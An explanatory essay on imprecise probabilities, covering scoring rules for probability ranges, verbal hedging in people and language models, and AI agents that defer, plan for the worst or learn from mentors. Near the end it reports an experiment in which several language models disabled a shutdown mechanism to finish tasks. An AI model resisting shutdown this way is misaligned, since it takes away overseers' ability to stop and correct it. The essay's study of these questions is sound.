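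Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, showed that no real-valued score is strictly proper for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, restate the result in a form with a short proof. They require an honest range to score at least as well as any other report under every probability in the range, and strictly better under at least one. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%, while Ben has no idea and would honestly say "0% to 100%".

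1. At every probability from 50% to 70%, Ann's report must have an expected score at least as high as Ben's, or she would have a reason to copy him.
2. At every probability from 0% to 100%, Ben's report must have an expected score at least as high as Ann's.
3. From 50% to 70%, the two expected scores must therefore be equal.
4. A report's expected score is p × (its score if it rains) + (1 − p) × (its score if it stays dry), which is a straight line in p. Two straight lines that agree at more than one point are the same line, so both reports earn the same in rain and the same in dry weather.

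The same argument works for any other range, so every range earns what "0% to 100%" earns. Ann therefore has no reason to give her real range, though she has no reason to lie either. A similar argument shows that single probabilities must also earn the same.

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that the philosopher James Joyce can't keep both his view that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and his view that a rational belief can be a set of probabilities. Someone who thinks evidence can justify a range independently of any score can accept the theorem and give up the first view.

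Singh and colleagues try to avoid the theorem's result by involving the person who will use the forecast. She pays the forecaster a share of what she gains by acting on it, and tells him how she will turn his range into a decision. If she always uses the midpoint, "50% to 70%" and "60%" lead to the same decision and the same payment, so he still has no reason to prefer the range. They therefore have her choose the weights on the two ends at random after he reports. He knows how likely each choice of weights is, but not which one she will use, so both ends of his range can affect his pay.

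Their proof makes the strong assumption that the forecaster applies her weights to his own beliefs too. Suppose she draws a point at random from the range he reports, and he pays the Brier penalty on that point. If he reports 50% to 70%, his expected penalty is about 0.003 higher than if he reports exactly 60%, whatever the true chance of rain is. A forecaster who noticed this would report 60%. The method works only if he lets her random weights settle his own indecision, which he has no obvious reason to do.

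In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues instead keep an ordinary score for single probabilities and ask which forecasts the forecaster would consider acceptable. Under E-admissibility, these are exactly the probabilities in her credal set, even if the set has gaps. Under maximality, the probabilities in the gaps and at the end points are also acceptable. Under maxmin expected utility, only one forecast is acceptable, and it depends on the score. If she puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70%, she would forecast 50% under the Brier score, because that guarantees the same penalty whether or not it rains, but about 58% under another score they describe.

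With the first two rules, an observer could in principle recover the range without a special score. But the score covers only one forecast, so it gives the forecaster a reason to pick an acceptable one and no reason to list all of them. Someone who asks for a range still has to trust the forecaster or check the ranges against many later results.

### Words and numbers

People and language models often express uncertainty with words such as "probably". *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose suitable words. In the test stories, an object is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the model can be certain, but if it rules out only one, the model should say that the object "might" be in one of the others. In other versions, the model could answer "I don't know" or rate its confidence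 from 1 to 5.

In the 300 stories that left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it used words and 27% of the time when it could say "I don't know". When it gave a rating, it chose 5 in 80% of these stories. The prompt for ratings didn't ask the model to answer the question first, so some of the 5s might have expressed certainty that nobody could tell.

Mazzaccara and colleagues also found a small group of internal features that make words like "might" more likely. Strengthening these features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 ratings. So a change inside a model can make its wording more cautious while its rating stays high. The study used one small model without step-by-step reasoning, and larger models may do better. It tested logic rather than factual knowledge, so it doesn't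 show how often such a model is right when it says "probably".

Words also affect how people and models act on a forecast. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 200 people in the UK to set the lowest price at which they would sell lottery tickets that paid 200p or nothing. One group saw the chance of winning as a percentage, while the other saw it as a phrase that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses in its reports.

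| Chance of winning | Phrase | Expected value | Average price with a percentage | Average price with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| 25% | Unlikely | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50% | About as likely as not | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75% | Likely | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99% | Virtually certain | 198p | 173p | 163p |

People disagreed widely about what the phrases meant. On average they took "likely" to mean 69%, but individual answers ranged from 25% to 100%. Bodenberger and Thommes then compared the percentage group with people who had translated the phrase roughly as intended, adjusting for age, gender and some other differences. Those who saw the phrase still asked for less than the percentage group, by 13.9p at 50% and 23.5p at 75%.

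A reader who takes "likely" to mean 75% can't be sure that the writer meant 75%, so the lower prices may reflect the same dislike of ambiguity that people show with Ellsberg's urns. The evidence is fairly weak, because only 51 people saw percentages and, without the matching, the differences at 50%, 75% and 99% were significant only at the loose 10% level. Lower prices also weren't always worse, since at 50% the people who saw the phrase came closer to the ticket's expected value.

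Language models can also choose differently when probabilities are given in words instead of numbers. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first estimated the percentage each model attached to a phrase by having it choose between, for example, a "likely" prize and the same prize at various percentages. They then replaced the percentages in a series of lotteries with phrases that meant about the same to that model. The models' choices still became less consistent, and their apparent attitudes to risk changed. Part of the change may come from imperfect matches, because the researchers had to rescale pairs of phrases so that their values added up to 100%.

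A forecaster whose evidence supports only "somewhere between 66% and 100%" can give that range alongside the word "likely" instead of inventing an exact percentage. Bodenberger and Thommes cite earlier experiments in which adding numerical ranges to phrases brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

### Who is left with the decision

A range is as useful as a single number when the best action is the same for every value in it. The walker should take his umbrella if the chance of rain is above 37.5%, so "50% to 70%" helps him as much as "60%", but "20% to 60%" leaves him undecided.

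Sets of labels work the same way. If one fungicide treats both rust and blight, a farmer who is told "rust or blight" knows enough to choose it. In the drone example, Tran and colleagues suggest that one expert might handle a whole group of diseases, in which case even a wrong label can lead to a visit from the right expert.

A set can also help when the user can find out more. A doctor who hears "flu or pneumonia" can order a chest X-ray instead of testing for a dozen other illnesses. If she has no X-ray machine and the two illnesses need different treatments, she may have to guess. In that case, if there is some evidence that pneumonia is more likely, the program should report it. Bodenberger and Thommes cite evidence that people like vague phrases partly because vagueness protects their credibility when a forecast is wrong. A program could likewise return wide sets if its developer counts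 errors but not the trouble that long lists cause.

If the program has no further information, leaving the decision to someone else can be right. Suppose its best estimate is that a new drug helps between 40% and 80% of patients, while the usual drug helps 50%. A patient who has tried the usual drug without success may want to try the new one, and a patient who is doing well on the usual drug may not. A single figure of 60% would hide the possibility that the new drug is worse.

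## AI agents that ask, hold back or plan for the worst

An AI agent is a program that can take actions, such as sending messages, moving money or controlling a machine, as well as answer questions. A user can ignore a bad answer, but an agent may have done something irreversible before anyone checks. Many agents now run on language models, so it matters how those models choose actions when they have no probabilities to use.

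### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families a choice between two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in an unstated ratio. Drawing a red ball won a prize. The researchers varied the size of the prize and the order of the options. Most models chose the urn with the known ratio almost every time, far more often than people usually do.

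This is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it looks. Only red won, so a model that put the chance of red in the unknown urn at 45% would choose the known urn to maximise expected value. The models also gave up nothing by choosing the known urn. Under Hurwicz's rule, a model would pick it every time whether its weight on the best case was 0.49 or 0. Even a model that valued the urns equally might habitually break ties in favour of the known one. To measure how strong the aversion is, an experimenter would have to remove red balls from the known urn until the model switched.

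*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used a better design. It used Ellsberg's pair of questions, which ask about one colour and then the other, so that choosing the known urn both times fits no single probability. Twelve older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, answered these questions 100 times each. All the answers from the four largest models either fitted expected utility or matched the common human pattern.

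Bini and colleagues tested the models' preferences on six topics, including ambiguity. Across all six, newer and larger models tended to answer more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers on four topics and Claude 2 on one. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility reduced human-like answers by only 3–4%.

Other changes had larger effects, so this may not reflect a settled attitude. One version of Olmo3 seemed neutral about ambiguity, but Tak and colleagues found that its choice mostly depended on the order of the options. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically, and its choices varied with whether it reasoned before answering. The researchers also added a pattern of internal activity associated with sadness to some models. This made Qwen3-4B and a reasoning version of Olmo3 choose the known urn less often, whereas instructing Qwen3-4B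 to act sad made it choose the known urn slightly more often. An agent following a rule for ambiguity would not change its choices for any of these reasons.

It is also hard to work out from a model's choices which rule it follows, if any. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, assumes that an agent picks each option with a probability proportional to

exp(s × the option's expected utility),

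where s measures how closely its choices track expected utility. If s is 0, the agent chooses at random. If s is 2 and one option is worth 0.5 more than the other, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time.

Helzner applied this to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using Ellsberg-style urns and insurance claims. He varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found a structured effect on s in two of the four model-task combinations. The method assumes a single probability distribution, so this was not a test of ambiguity aversion. Helzner also found that a realistic number of choices reveals little about an agent's beliefs and utilities, because many combinations of the two fit the same choices.

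A developer who wants an agent to handle ambiguity in a particular way therefore can't rely on the underlying model to do so, and probably has to build that rule into the agent.

### Deferring to a person

An agent can ask before it acts. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a robot whose goal is to maximise a person's utility but which is unsure what she values. Researchers call this setup an assistance game. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the robot off.

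Suppose an action is worth 10 if she would welcome it and −10 if she wouldn't, and the probability p that she would welcome it is between 0.2 and 0.8. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and stopping is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, deferring is worth 10p, because she allows the action only when it is good. If she misjudges with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

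10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −6 | 6 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Defer, if she never misjudges | 2 | 8 |
| Defer, if she misjudges 10% of the time | 1 | 7 |
| Defer, if she misjudges 30% of the time | −1 | 5 |

Deferring is better than stopping when p is above e, and better than acting when p is below 1 − e. If e is below 0.2, both conditions hold across the whole range, so the robot should defer whatever its attitude to ambiguity.

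If e is 0.3, the rules give different results. Maxmin expected utility recommends stopping, because deferring could be worth −1. Minimax regret recommends deferring, which falls short of the best option by at most 1 anywhere in the range, while acting and stopping can each fall short by 6. Maximality permits all three options.

Asking also takes up the person's time. If each question lowers the payoff by 1, e has to be below 0.1 for deferring to be best at every value of p. Frequent questions may also make her careless. Suppose she approves every good action but also 30% of the bad ones. At p = 0.2, deferring to her is worth 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the robot would do better to stop. If she approves everything, asking her has the same result as acting without asking, except that it takes up her time.

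In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove similar results for a robot that learns a person's values from her earlier choices. Deferring to her is always optimal if she never errs and the robot is uncertain, but never optimal if she sometimes errs and the robot is certain. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should build robots that represent their own uncertainty.

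The robot represents its uncertainty about what the person values as a single probability distribution, so it faces risk rather than Knightian uncertainty. The worked case suggests that the robot can still have reason to defer without that distribution, as long as the person judges well enough.

The harder condition is that she must know something the robot doesn't. This is plausible when the robot is unsure about her tastes, but much less so when both are unsure about the world. When the action would help only if a war broke out, her judgement might be no better than a coin toss. Deferring would then be worth 10p − 5, half as much as acting, so it could never be better than both acting and stopping. The robot may still have a good reason to ask her, such as her right to decide, but it shouldn't expect a better-informed decision.

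### People who cannot compare the options

A person may have no settled preference that the robot could learn. Suppose an AI assistant could book her trips faster by sharing her diary with a travel company. She counts this as a gain of 3 in convenience and a loss of 2 in privacy, but has no fixed way of trading one against the other.

If the assistant makes her choose, she has to put some weight w on convenience. Sharing the diary is then worth 3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2, so she agrees if w is above 40%. If w varies evenly between 30% and 50% from day to day, she will agree about half the time. An assistant that assumes there is one right answer will conclude that she is wrong half the time and that asking her is of little use.

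Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices can make a fully rational person look error-prone in this way. They note that developers usually train language models on forced choices, by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They propose letting people say that they can't compare the options. The robot then learns several utility functions instead of one, and neither acting nor stopping is ever better than deferring to a rational person on all of her utility functions at once.

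This restores less than it seems to, because sharing the diary without asking saves her time and so isn't worse by all of her values either. Under the theorem, the assistant may either ask or go ahead. Benavoli and colleagues close this gap by having an undecided robot take no action, which is similar to Bewley's status quo rule. The assistant then needs to know what the status quo is, which may be unclear if she has shared her diary with other companies before.

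### Infra-Bayesian agents

An agent can also plan for the worst without asking anyone. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, the agent takes a weighted average over the possibilities it has grounds to weight and assumes the worst about the rest.

Suppose a delivery robot has records showing that a bridge is open 90% of the time, but no information about whether a rival is trying to obstruct the robot. Taking the bridge is worth 10 if the bridge is open and nobody interferes, 2 if it is open and the rival interferes, and 0 if it is closed. The robot averages over the state of the bridge, which gives 9 without interference and 1.8 with it, and uses the lower figure as the route's score. It therefore prefers a longer route that is worth 5 in every case.

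So far this is maxmin expected utility with a particular credal set. The main difference is in how the agent learns. A Bayesian discards the possibilities that an observation rules out, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of what its plan would have earned in them. Each distribution in its set becomes a pair, which scores a plan as

(expected payoff from the possibilities that remain, without rescaling) + (expected payoff from those now ruled out).

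This prevents the change of mind in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, where a maxmin agent plans to pick blue but switches to red on hearing that the ball is not yellow. Let b be the chance of blue, so that yellow has a chance of 2/3 − b and would have paid 6. After the news, the infra-Bayesian agent scores its options as follows:

- Picking red is worth 6 × 1/3 + 6 × (2/3 − b) = 6 − 6b, which is 2 in the worst case.
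- Picking blue is worth 6b + 6 × (2/3 − b) = 4, whatever b is.

It therefore picks blue, as planned. (The full rule then rescales the scores, which doesn't change their order.) But its choice now depends on what it would have won if the ball had been yellow, although it knows that it isn't yellow. Someone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities should matter will find this as odd as the change of mind.

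### Testing the worst-case agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian agents. Most of the tests were bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called "arms", and receives a reward. When both kinds of agent used the same single set of weights, they made identical choices, as the theory predicts.

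In one test, arm 1 gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 did so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, this averages 0.3 less per round than arm 1 would have given, whereas always choosing arm 1 could average 0.5 less than arm 2.

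The Bayesian agents did worse in the worst case because the researchers gave them extreme priors, each with all its weight on one corner of the possible range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that treated all the permitted probabilities as equally likely would also choose arm 2.

The infra-Bayesian agent also stays with arm 2 however often arm 1 does better. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an opponent might make arm 1 look attractive as a trap. But an agent that sees only the result of the arm it chooses could use a relative of the Hedge algorithm. If nobody sets the probabilities after seeing the agent's pick, its expected earnings over many rounds would be nearly as high as those of the better single arm. Since arm 2 always pays at least 0.4 on average, the agent would keep almost all of that guarantee and could still benefit if arm 1 stayed ahead.

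Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to decline a second, smaller prize. The infra-Bayesian agent chose optimally at every level of predictor accuracy. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, so the test provides little evidence of how the agent handles unknown probabilities.

In the most informative test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put weights on which arm gave rewards more often, but none on whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected value.

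| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. It lost 0.4 in each round that it avoided the better arm, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to about 99 such rounds.

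The regret figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trapped arm. Each pull then yields 9.6 less on average than the safe arm, while avoiding the same arm in a safe world, where it is the better one, gives up 0.4. An agent that learned nothing along the way should therefore avoid that arm whenever the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian agent needn't be a pessimist to do this, since a prior of 5% on a risky world would be enough. The Bayesian agent that failed was very confident, and wrong, that the world was safe.

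Neither agent had a good way to find out which kind of world it was in. The overconfident Bayesian could learn of the danger only by suffering a catastrophe, and a 1% chance per pull means about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better arm, so it never collected the evidence that might have shown that arm to be safe.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

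An agent that can ask for help has a third way to learn. In 2024, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell analysed an agent that faces a situation in each round and can ask a mentor what to do. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its payoffs. The agent tries to survive nearly as often as the mentor would, while asking as rarely as possible.

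They first proved that this is impossible in general. An agent must either keep asking in a fixed share of rounds or almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. Suppose it faces 1,000 unrelated situations, each with one safe action and one that has a 10% chance of disaster. If it asks about half of them and guesses the rest, each guess has a 5% chance of disaster. Its chance of getting through all 500 guesses without a disaster is less than one in a billion.

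The agent does much better if the mentor follows a pattern that the agent can learn. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the mentor takes one action below some threshold and another above it. The agent asks only when a number falls between the highest one it knows to be below the threshold and the lowest one it knows to be above it. If the numbers are drawn uniformly at random and the threshold is 0.5, the agent will ask about 18 times in 10,000 rounds on average and never make a mistake. An opponent who chose the numbers could make it ask every time by always picking one inside the remaining gap.

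Plaut and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent that could learn the mentor's type of policy if mistakes were harmless can also learn it when mistakes are harmful, as long as it can ask for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. Over time, the share of rounds in which it asks for help and its shortfall compared with the mentor both approach zero. The researchers later extended the approach to environments in which an action can permanently change what happens next.

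These guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor runs a 1% risk of disaster in each round, she and an agent that matches her each have only about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The mentor also has to answer before the agent needs to act.

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described an agent that plans for the worst and can ask for help. It has a list of models of the world and updates a probability for each. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a chosen level. It then judges each plan by the selected model in which that plan does worst. It can hand control to a mentor when the mentor's way of acting looks better than its own best plan.

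Suppose the level is 90% and four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. The agent keeps the first three, because the first two total only 85%. A plan worth 5 under the first model, 4 under the second and −100 under the third gets its worst value, −100, as its score, so the agent defers to a mentor whose actions are worth 2. If later observations shift the probabilities to 70%, 27%, 2% and 1%, the agent keeps only the first two models. The plan now scores 4, and the agent can act on its own.

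Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event of a kind that hasn't happened before. Its chance of deferring to its mentor approaches zero, and it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The designers don't have to describe the events they fear, which helps when nobody can list them all.

The proof assumes that the agent's list of models includes a correct one from the start, but Lehman and colleagues doubt that this holds for learning programs. The agent is an idealisation that no one could run in full. The guarantee covers only unprecedented events, so if the mentor once caused a flood, the agent may cause another.

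### When stopping is not safe

All these agents need a safe option. The robot in the assistance game can stop for a payoff of 0, the infra-Bayesian agent has an arm without a trap, and the learning agents have a mentor who is always available. In 2025, Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut analysed an agent that has no mentor but can abstain in any round for a reward of 0.

An agent must also stop when someone tells it to. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down before finishing. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that are supposed to take priority.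 Newer models may behave differently.

A fixed reward for obeying an instruction doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey it. If obeying is worth 50 and each remaining task is worth 10, an agent with six tasks left gains more by ignoring the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues would instead rank the instruction above every task, so the agent would consider task rewards only when choosing among options that obey it. They admit that absolute priorities work badly for vaguer rules. An agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

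Even a perfectly obedient agent can do harm by stopping at the wrong time. A program that stops partway through a transfer may have taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into the other. A car that stops in the fast lane because its software is unsure may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent.

In the assistance game, suppose the robot is already halfway through the action, and stopping now is worth −8 instead of 0. Asking a person who never misjudges would then replace the bad outcome of −10 with −8, a gain over carrying on of 2(1 − p), which is between 0.4 and 1.6. If waiting for her answer reduces the payoff by 2, the robot should carry on at every probability in the range. Before it started, when stopping was worth 0 and asking had no penalty, it should have asked at every probability in the same range.

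Benavoli and colleagues recognise that stopping safely depends on an agent's surroundings. Their example is an aircraft's autopilot, which people can switch off because a qualified pilot is there to take over. But a qualified pilot isn't always enough. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had to take over suddenly and with unreliable instruments. They misunderstood what was happening and stalled the plane, which crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

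Designers can often make stopping safer. Banking systems usually group the withdrawal and deposit in a transfer so that either both take effect or neither does. An agent can copy files and check the copies before it deletes the originals. It can also ask all its questions before it begins a step it can't safely interrupt. These measures work only for interruptions someone has foreseen.

If nobody knows how much harm stopping would do, caution may not favour doing so. Suppose stopping halfway could be worth anything from −8 to 0, carrying on has an expected value between −6 and 6, and there is no time to ask. Maxmin expected utility recommends carrying on, because the worst case is −6, compared with −8 for stopping. An agent that treats stopping as a guaranteed 0 would stop.
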